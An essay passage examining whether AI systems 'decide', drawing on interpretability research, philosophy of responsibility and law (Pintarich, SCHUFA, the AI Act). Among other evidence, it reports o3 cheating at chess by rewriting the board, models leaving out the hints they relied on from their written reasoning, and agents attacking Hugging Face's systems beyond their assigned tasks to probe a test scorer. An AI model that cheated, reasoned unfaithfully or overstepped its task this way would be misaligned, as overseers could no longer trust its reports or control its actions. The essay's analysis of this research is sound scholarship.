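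When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature for "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed the rhyme feature instead, the line ended in "jaguar". They also inserted features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. The rest of the line usually changed to fit that word. For example, a line about moonlight that had ended in "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

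An act is an option for a program if the program includes it in a comparison and would perform it if it ranked highest. The couplet comes close to meeting both conditions. The network represented "habit" as well as "rabbit", and it ended the line with "habit" when "rabbit" was suppressed. A network that labels photographs may also have several labels active before it settles on one, but that label doesn't guide further steps. In the couplet, the feature for "rabbit" made the model more likely to write "like a" before the rhyme, and suppressing that feature changed those words too. In this respect the planned word resembles an intention in Mele's sense.

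It is less clear that the model ranked the two words by their expected results. McCarthy's greedy John compares what would follow from each of his actions. The experiment shows that sound activated both words and that the model used one of them, but not that it worked out, even roughly, what each line would be like and preferred one. McCarthy would accept very rough sketches of the results, but the model might have used "rabbit" only because rabbits are associated with carrots.

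Lindsey and colleagues also describe limits to this evidence. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. The experiment shows that a language model can represent alternatives and carry out one of them, but not how often models do so, or whether the lender's agent did so before it wrote to the applicant.

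Another of their examples shows intermediate steps but no alternatives. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It inferred the answer in two steps, but it did not choose between the cities in any interesting sense. If "decide" applies here, it means deciding *that* something is so. Signs of reasoning inside a model are therefore not enough to show that it decided what to do.

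### Written reasons

Most people who use an agent cannot inspect its network, but they can often read its reasoning. The lender's agent might record that it considered refusing, thought the applicant's income was unclear, and therefore sent an email asking for a payslip. If that comparison really led to the email, the agent compared its options in words that anyone could read.

A model's account of how it reached an answer may not match what happened inside it. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for $36 + 59$. Inside the network, one path estimated that the answer was near 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to calculate that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch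 to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, most of which presumably describe how people add.

That explanation came after the answer, whereas the agent's reasoning comes before its action. But reasoning written in advance can also leave out what mattered. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as the right answer hidden in the accompanying data. The hint often caused a model to switch to that answer, but the written reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Some researchers have taken such omissions as a sign of deception. Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody has said how many omissions to expect from a model that was not being deceptive.

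Their objection counts against the charge of deception, but the reasoning was still incomplete. The lender's agent could write three sensible sentences about income even though a previous clerk's remark in the file had decided the outcome. An applicant who asked for the reasons would get only the sentences about income.

Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer. In the experiment with cover letters, Khan and colleagues compared the ratings that models gave directly with those they gave after writing their reasons, keeping the letters and the rating scale the same. Ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions changed significantly. The simplest explanation is that the ratings depended on the reasons written before them, although the instruction to give reasons might have had this effect whatever the model wrote. Engineers could test this for a particular agent by reversing its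 written comparison. If the agent then refused the application, the comparison would be part of how it selected the act.

None of this counts much against the technical sense, which does not require a decider to describe its own workings. Few people could describe how their brains add. The ordinary sense also requires reasons that the decider can own and answer for. A model that explains a sum by describing someone else's method has not yet given reasons of that kind. People sometimes give false reasons too, but they can also give true ones, and so may models when the written comparison actually determines the act.

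### Free will in Minecraft

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, draws a much bolder conclusion about agents. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* summarises his 2025 study, which finds that agents built on language models meet three conditions for free will taken from Dennett and List. They pursue goals, make genuine choices and control their actions. His examples are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft.

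Martela says these agents have "functional" free will. According to ZME Science, the idea does not address whether anyone is truly free. He argues that to understand the latest agents and predict their behaviour, "we need to assume they have free will", as quoted in The Debrief.

Voyager is a reasonable example. It experiments in the game and improves a library of skills, so a list of fixed responses would describe it badly. Someone who knows what it is trying to build can predict much of what it will do next. But an observer could make those predictions by assuming that Voyager has goals and compares ways of reaching them, without also assuming that it has free will. Spitenik is even weaker evidence, because it is an imaginary drone and its inventor decided how it behaves.

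The experiments on real models give Martela's conditions mixed support. Inserting "green" changed the whole line of a poem, which is the kind of evidence his condition of control requires. But reversing a list of answers changed models' responses, which is evidence against control by steady goals. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List's framework confuses functional autonomy with responsibility. If that is right, the objection applies to Martela too, since he uses the same framework.

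### The chimpanzee and the actor

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think researchers are too quick to credit models with mental states. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers thought she had made up a new phrase. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

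Some experiments on models have similar faults, according to Summerfield and colleagues. In one, researchers showed models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. Because the models often answered correctly, the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not necessarily know whether its own computer is indoors. In other experiments, models received conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues observe that nobody would call a model a threat to humanity if conflicting instructions made it waver between two desserts.

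They do not dismiss every finding. In a study of models that played chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. They accept that this was cheating, but criticise the study for also counting unexpected moves, which could just be bad ones, as attempts to confuse the opponent. Rewriting the board is not a legal move, so o3 was not selecting only from the options the rules allow.

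Their criticism applies more clearly to some verbs than to others. They object to saying that models "understand that they are scheming" or that a model "pretends", since pretending requires keeping a real identity in mind while acting out another. But they also write that an agent may "autonomously decide" to download software, and they refer to a model's "decision" between two goals. They may have slipped. A more charitable reading is that they use "decide" in something like the technical sense, which doesn't commit them to saying that models have beliefs or desires.

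Their other main argument is that a model can play many roles and has no single identity. They compare it to an actor who plays a gangster. The gangster's actions on stage tell the audience little about what the actor wants. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that models do not always play roles well. When they asked models to answer surveys as people from particular countries would, using an ordinary prompt, the models' answers differed from real people's about six times as much as people's answers differed between countries. With an optimised prompt, the ratio was still almost two to one.

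The comparison with acting is a good reason not to infer lasting desires from one performance. But an actor who improvises still has to select each line, so the comparison doesn't show that nothing was decided. Unlike an actor's role on a stage, the role of an agent with tools can also have real effects. If the lender's agent plays a cautious loan officer and sends a refusal, the applicant doesn't get the loan. It may be more accurate to say that this agent, with these instructions and this application, selected the refusal than to say that "the model" did, since the same model could have played a generous officer a minute later.

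Investigators have to choose such words when something goes wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. This wording is cautious because it includes "seemed" and makes the attack the grammatical subject, which leaves open who had the motive.

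The statement rests partly on the agents' written reasoning, which can be incomplete, and METR adds that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But the investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, not just a few anecdotes. They also report that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so following instructions is not an obvious explanation. Distinguishing the two motives also allows some prediction, because an agent that only wanted the answers would have little reason to continue once it had them, while one that wanted to know how the scorer worked might go on.

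## Does the wording change who is held responsible?

Suppose a newspaper reports that a lender's program decided to refuse the applicant at 20 per cent. If Hill's worry is justified, readers will blame the lender less than if the newspaper had written that the lender refused her. If Moor's worry is justified, readers of a newspaper that avoids the word "decided" will overestimate how much control the lender's staff still had. Both predictions are about what readers believe, so experiments can test them. Both could be correct, since one concerns blame and the other concerns control.

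### A portrait at Christie's

The most relevant experiment is about art. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold the portrait *Edmond de Belamy* for 432,500 dollars, more than forty times its estimate, after announcing that an artificial intelligence had created it. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out that this left out many people. The Paris collective Obvious, which kept all the money, had selected, printed and marketed the picture, apparently using code that the 19-year-old Robbie Barrat had put online.

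Epstein and colleagues gave a short story about such a picture to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (about 130, judging by the reported statistics). Participants who saw the AI as more humanlike than the median participant also gave it more responsibility, an average of 4.75 against 3.03 for the others. But they gave no less to the artist who had used it, and they gave more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm and to the "crowd" whose work had supplied its training data.

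Everyone in that study read the same description of the AI, so it could not show the effect of wording. In a second study, with about 320 people, Epstein and colleagues varied the description. Some participants read about a tool used by an artist, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. Those who read about the AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and the technologist, and less to the human artist. They also gave the technologist a larger share, and the human artist a smaller share, of $400,000 in prize money or fines.

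So the humanlike description moved responsibility from the person who used the system towards the person who built it, rather than making people in general look less responsible. If loans work the same way, "the program decided" would make the lender look less responsible and the company that supplied the program more so. That is still a reason for concern, because the lender often writes the announcement. But participants held the artist more responsible than any other person, whichever story they read.

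The AI artist in one story also did more by itself than the AI tool in the other, so participants may have excused the human artist because he had done less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this explanation from the effect of the wording. If participants blamed the artist less because he hardly worked on the picture, they were responding to the facts, and critics of the word "decided" don't object to that.

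### Nouns, trucks and trust

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) varied the noun but kept the facts and the verb constant. In one of its studies, 622 people read about something that assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated staff in a call centre. The text called it an algorithm, an automated system, an artificial intelligence, a computer program, a robot, a sophisticated statistical model or a manager. Every version stated that it "makes a decision autonomously without human intervention".

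Average trust in the systems varied with the noun, from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale for evaluating staff and from 4.60 to 5.28 for assigning jobs. "Statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating staff and the worst for assigning jobs, so no noun makes a system sound better for every task. The noun could also change a study's conclusion. Participants trusted a manager significantly more than an "algorithm" to assign jobs, but not significantly more than a "computer program". Langer and colleagues did not ask whom participants would blame for an unfair evaluation, so these results provide little evidence about Hill's worry.

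In another of their studies, 397 people each rated one of ten nouns, with no description of what the thing did. They thought people could control a "computer program" better than an "artificial intelligence". A lender that calls its system a computer program could therefore give customers the impression that its staff have more control over it. Moor feared that kind of misunderstanding, although he was thinking of a verb. The ratings cannot show which impression would be more accurate.

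In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) described sixteen invented products in both humanlike and neutral terms, varying the verbs along with much else. A self-driving truck, for example, "always chooses the most optimal route" in one version and "is always sent along" that route in the other. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one in each style, and picked the one they trusted more. When asked about their own use, they picked the humanlike description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51 per cent), a margin that chance could easily produce.

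Humanlike wording made a difference for a few products. It helped an app for choosing shares, for example, and hurt a surveillance drone. But the study does not support the general fear that such wording makes people trust machines more, at least after reading a few sentences. The contrast between the two styles was weaker than it might have been, because even the neutral description of a truck included the phrase "never gets tired or distracted". Someone could also trust the truck equally under both descriptions and still blame its owner less for a crash if the truck "chose" its route.

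None of these experiments varied only the verb and then measured blame. Nor did Hou and colleagues, who measured views of AI in general. A more direct test would give all participants the same facts about the refused loan and vary only whether the program "decided on", "calculated" or "returned" a refusal. Participants would then say how far the lender is to blame and how much control its staff had over the case. Their answers about blame would test Hill's prediction, and their answers about control would test Moor's.

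### Harm that nobody answers for

Such experiments show whom people blame, not whom they should blame. Philosophers who study the latter often discuss the responsibility gap, harm for which nobody seems answerable. Trystan Goetze, writing for the Blog of the APA, derives the gap from two conditions that philosophers commonly place on moral responsibility. A person must have controlled the action that caused the harm and been in a position to know what they were doing.

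If the lender's program refuses applicants without anyone's approval, no employee controls any particular refusal. If nobody can predict how it will treat an unusual applicant, nobody meets the second condition either. The program itself cannot answer for the refusal. When dozens of people each contributed a little to the system, each person's share may be too small to justify much blame.

None of this depends on the verb. If the newspaper writes "calculated" instead of "decided", the staff still neither approved nor foresaw the refusal. Better wording could not close a responsibility gap, though it might help readers notice one.

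In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) suspects that talk of machine decisions has encouraged philosophers to see gaps in responsibility. He quotes ethicists who write that weapons "choose their own targets" and that driverless cars make life-and-death decisions. He observes that such writers tend to go on to treat the machines as acting independently of any person. Robert Sparrow, for instance, argued in 2007 that programmers cannot fully predict what a robot weapon will do and that commanders' orders do not fully determine it. Since punishing the robot would be pointless, he concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible.

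Nyholm replies that a machine's unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does. A responsibility gap arises only if the machine acts as an independent agent, and he denies that today's automated cars and weapons do. They pursue goals and follow rules, but people set the goals, supervise the machines, and can stop or update them. He therefore describes people and machines as collaborators, with the people in charge.

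His comparison is a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, is supervising it, and is the only fully responsible agent, so the adult is to blame. Saying that the child decided where to point the gun would not make the adult less guilty. If that is right, saying "the program decided" need not excuse the lender either, even if careless readers infer that it does.

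The harder question is which people are responsible. Nyholm discusses two crashes from 2016. When a Google self-driving car hit a bus, the company accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck, killing the man in the car, Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each answer can make sense, depending on whether the person in the car is supervising it or the company's engineers are monitoring and updating it. He suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works. Ownership and people's roles matter too.

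For the loan program, most of these questions point to the lender's managers. They set the cost of a default, see the program's results and can switch it off. The supplier probably understands the program better. An angry applicant is most likely to reach the clerk who posts the letters, who may have no say in any of this. Epstein and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for this tendency to direct outrage at whoever is nearest.

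Nyholm's model could make the same mistake if a company can make someone a supervisor just by calling them one. He reports Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument that accidents with automated cars will be too rare for anyone to expect drivers to stay alert for them. A driver who cannot realistically step in is not supervising in any useful sense, and neither is an employee who has ten seconds to approve each refusal. Who can stop the machine must therefore be judged by what people can do in practice.

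Nyholm also grants that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of advanced machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to that loss of control than a loan program does. But OpenAI was running the test, so some of his questions have an obvious answer even in that case.

*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* applies an idea like Nyholm's to art. It describes a "collaborator" framing, in which the system contributes variation while the person directs, selects and remains accountable. Epstein and colleagues compared only the tool and artist framings, so their results do not show whether readers told of a collaboration would hold the person in charge responsible, as Nyholm thinks they should.

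Goetze offers another account, which does not require anyone to deserve blame. When a small child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents may not have controlled or foreseen it, but we expect them to apologise and put things right. Goetze thinks the developers and users of a program have a similar connection to what it does. They should explain its refusals, apologise for its errors, and replace the program if they cannot explain it. These steps, if someone takes them, would help a wrongly refused applicant more than a philosophical verdict about blame would. Goetze intends them to add to legal and professional rules, not replace them.

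### Three kinds of machine agency

The word "autonomous" causes much the same trouble as "decided". Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman tried to sort it out in 2014 by distinguishing three kinds of agency, which Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, explains and criticises:

- Causal agency: a machine helps to bring something about in combination with people, as a search engine does.
- Acting for someone: a machine performs a task on a person's behalf, as an online trading platform does the work of a stockbroker.
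- Autonomous agency: a machine or person acts independently.

Johnson and Noorman split the last kind in two. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human control. Moral philosophers use the word in a stronger sense, for the capacity to choose freely how to act. Johnson and Noorman attribute that capacity only to people and regard it as necessary for moral responsibility. They warn that confusing the two senses can have moral consequences.

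The loan program acts for the lender, but the solicitor's case showed that acting for someone else is compatible with making decisions. Johnson and Noorman would add that doing the same job as a person does not give a machine the same moral standing. A traffic light and a police officer can both direct traffic, but only the officer can be at fault for doing it badly.

Tollon accepts the first two kinds of agency but objects to both senses of "autonomous". Against the engineers' sense, Tollon argues that people prepare a system, run it, find its errors and repair it, so its performance is always partly their work. But a program that refuses loans at three in the morning is operating without human control at that moment, even if engineers repaired it the day before. The repairs matter more for responsibility than for autonomy, because somebody could have noticed unfair refusals during each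 one.

The objection to the moral sense is stronger. Johnson bases human responsibility on a freedom that she thinks determinism would rule out. Tollon replies that we would then have to settle the dispute about free will before we could say who is responsible for anything. Tollon prefers to keep autonomy and responsibility apart, and gives the example of a drone that flies by itself to a location a person has programmed. If the person chose the wrong location and civilians die, the drone was autonomous in the engineers' sense, but the person made the error.

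### The slide from 1979

The IBM slide stating that a computer must never make a management decision, because it can never be held accountable, has an uncertain history. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, describes it as a page from internal training and reports what others have learned about it. Someone found it in their father's work papers, which a flood later destroyed. IBM's archivists could not find a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The image seems to have first appeared online in February 2017. The slide may well be genuine, but it is poor evidence of IBM's policy in 1979.

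The slide's conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. The bank robbery is a counterexample, and so is any firm whose managers answer for what a trainee decides. A weaker rule would let a computer make a management decision only if some person answers for it. A lender could follow or break that rule whether it says its program "decides" or only "calculates".

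### One refusal in other words

Hill looked for a better verb but was not satisfied with any she found. Changing the subject as well allows other sentences. For the applicant at 20 per cent, the lender set the cost of a default, the program selected refusal, and no employee looked at her application. "The program decided to refuse the loan" leaves out the lender's part, and the alternatives leave out other parts of what happened.

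| Wording | What it loses |
|---|---|
| The program calculated that it should refuse the loan. | the lender's judgement of how bad a default is, which now sounds like arithmetic |
| The program returned "refused". | the lender, and the comparison between approving and refusing |
| The programmed assumptions resulted in a refusal. | the part that came from repayment records and not from anyone's assumptions |
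| The lender refused the loan. | the program, and with it the fact that no employee looked at the application |
| The lender used a program to refuse the loan. | whether an employee checked the result |

"Calculated" fits the 20 per cent but not the refusal, which also depended on what the lender cared about. "The lender refused the loan" best addresses Hill's worry because it names the party that should answer for the refusal. Naming the lender also makes it the worst wording for Moor's worry, since a reader would naturally picture a loan officer. "Used a program" is a compromise, but it could suggest that someone looked at the result before acting on it, as people usually do with calculators and spreadsheets.

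Neutral wording can also mislead people by accident. Inie and colleagues described an email app as powered by "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence". One participant wrote that they would trust it with their data more than any AI, evidently without realising that the two phrases described the same product.

Adding a clause clarifies responsibility more than replacing the verb does, as in "Under the lender's rule, a program refused the loan, and no employee looked at the application." This names the lender and shows that a program controlled the case. Changing "refused" to "decided to refuse" would affect neither point. The sentence still omits how the lender weighed a default against a repayment, and at sixteen words instead of seven, it is unlikely to become a headline.

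## What do laws and technical standards count as a decision?

Courts, legislators and standards committees have to settle what counts as a decision, because rights and duties depend on it. If a tax office has decided to cancel a debt, it may not be able to reverse the decision. If a credit agency's score is a decision about a customer, the agency may owe her an explanation. Some institutions look for a mental process, some for a task the machine performs, and some for an effect on somebody's life, so they can reach opposite answers about the same output.

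### A letter that nobody read

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a case in the Federal Court of Australia, arose from a tax debt. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, took on the request and discussed payment with Pintarich and his accountant.

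On 8 December the tax office sent Pintarich a letter that said "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" if he paid by 30 January 2015. The letter described the sum as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day. The payment was about $318,000 less than the balance on his account. The tax office later refused to cancel the interest and said it had issued the letter in error.

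Celantano had typed details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system composed the letter and sent it from another place, and he never read it. He testified that the sentence about interest should not have been there. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so large a sum.

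All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, but they disagreed about whether the tax office had decided to cancel the interest. Both sides accepted that if the office had made that decision in December 2014, it could not decide the matter again.

Two of the judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that such a decision needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion, but nobody at the tax office had reached one, so there was no decision and Pintarich lost. The two judges conceded that this might seem unfair to him, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

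They took their formula from a case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the staff, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in new arguments. The court had to work out whether the decision was already final. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the court had no reason to consider whether a decision could exist without a mental process.

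Justice Kerr, who dissented, used this difference against the majority. He also cited a case in which two organisations had applied to a local council to hold a beach polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council granted one application, and a court held that by doing so it had decided to refuse the other, even without considering the refusal separately. The majority did not reject that ruling, but replied that it concerned a different issue, whether the refusal was open to review. They accepted that their own formula might not fit every legal question.

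Kerr's own test considered the official's role, whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether "the world at large" would take the result for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but Celantano was an authorised officer dealing with a request that the office had given him. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs and sends it without checking. He argued that if officials could disown such letters, nobody could rely on what the letters said, including the bank that had lent Pintarich the money.

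Kerr added that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already use automated systems to make decisions in bulk. In this case, however, the court had to settle whether a person's slip counted as that person's decision. The tax office's computer filled in a template without comparing alternatives, so it made no decision even in the technical sense.

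The majority's requirement of a mental act is easier to defend in law than in the philosophical debate about the will, because statutes often require an official to think about something. For example, the tax office may cancel interest if special circumstances make this "fair and reasonable", and somebody has to consider whether they do. In Pintarich's case, the requirement protected the tax office from the consequences of its own letter, but it could also hurt an agency. If a computer sent out a demand for money that the law left to an official's judgement, the recipient could argue that nobody had decided she owed it.

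### Treating the program's output as the minister's

A parliament can avoid this difficulty with a deeming provision, which requires courts to treat one thing as if it were another. Kerr mentions section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows a computer program to make decisions that are treated as those of a government agency. Similarly, section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for a program to make certain decisions, which the law then treats as the minister's own.

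Such provisions describe the program as making a decision and then assign that decision to someone else. In Moor's terms, the program supplies the ability to decide while the minister keeps the power. The purpose is to make the output legally valid and to give people someone to take to court. Legislators can do this without taking a view on whether the program has a mind, just as they can treat a company as a legal person without thinking it has a body.

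Australia has no single rule of this kind. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counts 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. Some include detailed safeguards, while others only give permission. An inquiry into "Robodebt", an unlawful scheme that automated the recovery of supposed welfare debts, had strongly criticised this piecemeal approach.

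Deeming is easy to accept when the program checks a plain fact, such as whether a business name is already on the register, but more troubling when the official was supposed to exercise judgement. *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts the federal government's bills (OPC), warns that Senate committees will look closely at any bill that lets a system make "discretionary or evaluative" decisions. They will also consider whether the system might apply fixed criteria inflexibly to cases that deserve individual attention. The guidance mentions decisions about whether someone is a fit and proper person or whether a course of action is in the public interest.

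At least one proposal seems to go further than the older provisions. Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* reports that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would allow computers to automate discretion, evaluative judgements and even "formation of state of mind". If that is accurate, the bill would deal directly with the obstacle in Pintarich's case, because a court could treat an official as satisfied of something even though no official had in fact considered it.

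The government has been working on a general framework since it opened a consultation in November 2024, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a report on Chaney's website, the bill would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, and would let people override a computer. The government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own version.

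Corrs' *Automated decision-making* explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must disclose their use of automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The duty covers programs that make a decision or do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It applies without anyone having to establish a mental process, so Australian law can require a mental process for a valid tax decision but not for a duty to disclose. The tax rule determines whether an official has used a power, while the privacy rule is meant to let people know how organisations treat them.

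### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies only if the decision has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation does not define "decision".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to give the word "decision" a meaning in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

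OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and gave a rough outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, citing business confidentiality. It also said that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against the company. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

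SCHUFA's argument is reasonable. The company's program, like COMPAS, only produced a score, and someone else acted on it. The technical sense of "decision" also supports the company, because its computer did not choose among several acts it could perform.

The CJEU nevertheless held that producing the score was itself a decision. The GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU concluded from this, and from the wording about significant effects, that the concept is broad enough to include a calculated probability. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A score that plays such a "determining role" in the outcome significantly affects the person, so the company that produces it has made a decision about her.

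The court's most persuasive argument was that the narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. People subject to automated decisions can demand meaningful information about the logic behind them. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't have it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case gave the court its first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

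Suppose the lender in our example buys the figure of 20 per cent from a credit agency instead of calculating it. If the lender nearly always refuses applicants above 16.7 per cent, then under the SCHUFA judgment the agency has already made a decision about this applicant when it sends the figure. If the lender treats the figure as one consideration among many and often lends to people at 20 per cent, the agency has probably not made a decision, even though its computer performs the same calculation.

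The court's ruling makes more sense as a way of assigning duties than as a description of what happens inside computers. A company whose output effectively settles whether people get loans has to meet the conditions for automated decisions, whatever it calls that output. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If it rests on a contract or consent, the person can insist that a human intervene and can contest the result.

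The approach also stops a bank from avoiding the rule by employing a clerk to confirm every refusal and then saying that the process is no longer solely automated. After the SCHUFA judgment, the agency's earlier decision still falls under Article 22 even if a clerk signs the refusal, because no person took part in producing the score.

The judges interpreted Article 22 as it stood in 2023. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to clarify when automated decisions are lawful. The new wording would change the permissions but keep the reference to legal or similarly significant effects, on which the court's definition depends.

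### Predictions, recommendations and decisions

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can influence physical or virtual environments. A decision here is one of several kinds of output, and an engineer could recognise it from what the system does.

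The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition describe decisions as conclusions or choices that a system makes, and associate them with processes that run without human intervention. A recommendation becomes a decision when a system applies it automatically. On that account, a program that suggests refusing an applicant makes a recommendation as long as an employee considers the suggestion, but makes a decision if its output goes directly to the system that closes applications.

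SCHUFA's score therefore looks like a prediction under the AI Act, although producing it can count as a decision under the GDPR. The two laws don't contradict each other, because they use the word for different purposes. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company has extra duties if it has made a decision. In the AI Act's definition, either a prediction or a decision is enough, and the list of outputs shows how broad the definition is meant to be. The Act generally classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, whether they only score people or refuse them credit.

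The definition shows that legislators found the modest sense useful. They could write that a system generates decisions and still place every duty on the companies and public bodies that build or use it. The definition does not support the claim that machines decide in the ordinary sense.

### Germany keeps discretion for people

German administrative law deals more with which kinds of question a machine may settle than with what "decision" means. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is an order, decision or other measure by which an authority settles an individual case with direct legal effect outside the authority.

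Discretion means that the law lets the authority choose what to do once the facts are clear. A margin of assessment means that the law uses a concept, such as someone's suitability for a post, that the authority may apply with limited review by the courts. Suppose a town must give a parking permit to every resident who owns a registered car and has paid the fee. A computer could check these conditions, so the town could fully automate the permits if a legal provision allowed it. But if the town *may* give a permit to a non-resident in cases of hardship, somebody has to consider how serious the hardship is and whether it justifies a permit.

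Under this distinction, the Australian power to cancel interest where this is fair and reasonable would clearly be one for a human to exercise. Germany and Australia address much the same concern, but Germany does so through a condition in a general statute, while the Australian committees scrutinise one bill at a time.

In German law, Section 35a permits full automation where the law has already fixed the answer, but not where somebody still has to compare the possible outcomes and judge which is better. A machine may issue a decision in the legal sense partly because so little is left to decide in any other sense. The section therefore offers little support to the philosophical claim that machines decide, since it allows full automation where there is the least reason to say that a machine decides anything.

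Section 35a limits which tasks an authority may hand over to machines, so people can still ask an official for an exception, the kind of case that Solove and Matsumi think machines handle badly. Unlike the majority in Pintarich's case, it does not require evidence of what went on in a particular official's mind.

### Why car engineers avoid "autonomous"

Engineers have also disagreed about which words to use. SAE International, a professional body for engineers, publishes J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. Its 2021 edition advises against using "autonomous", "self-driving" or "robotic" to describe driving automation.

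One of its reasons is that "autonomous" has lost its original meaning. Researchers in robotics and AI had long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People then extended it to everything such a system does, until it meant little more than "automated". This broader use hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help. A car that needs data from other vehicles or a control centre to drive safely is cooperating with them, but calling it "autonomous" suggests that it isn't.

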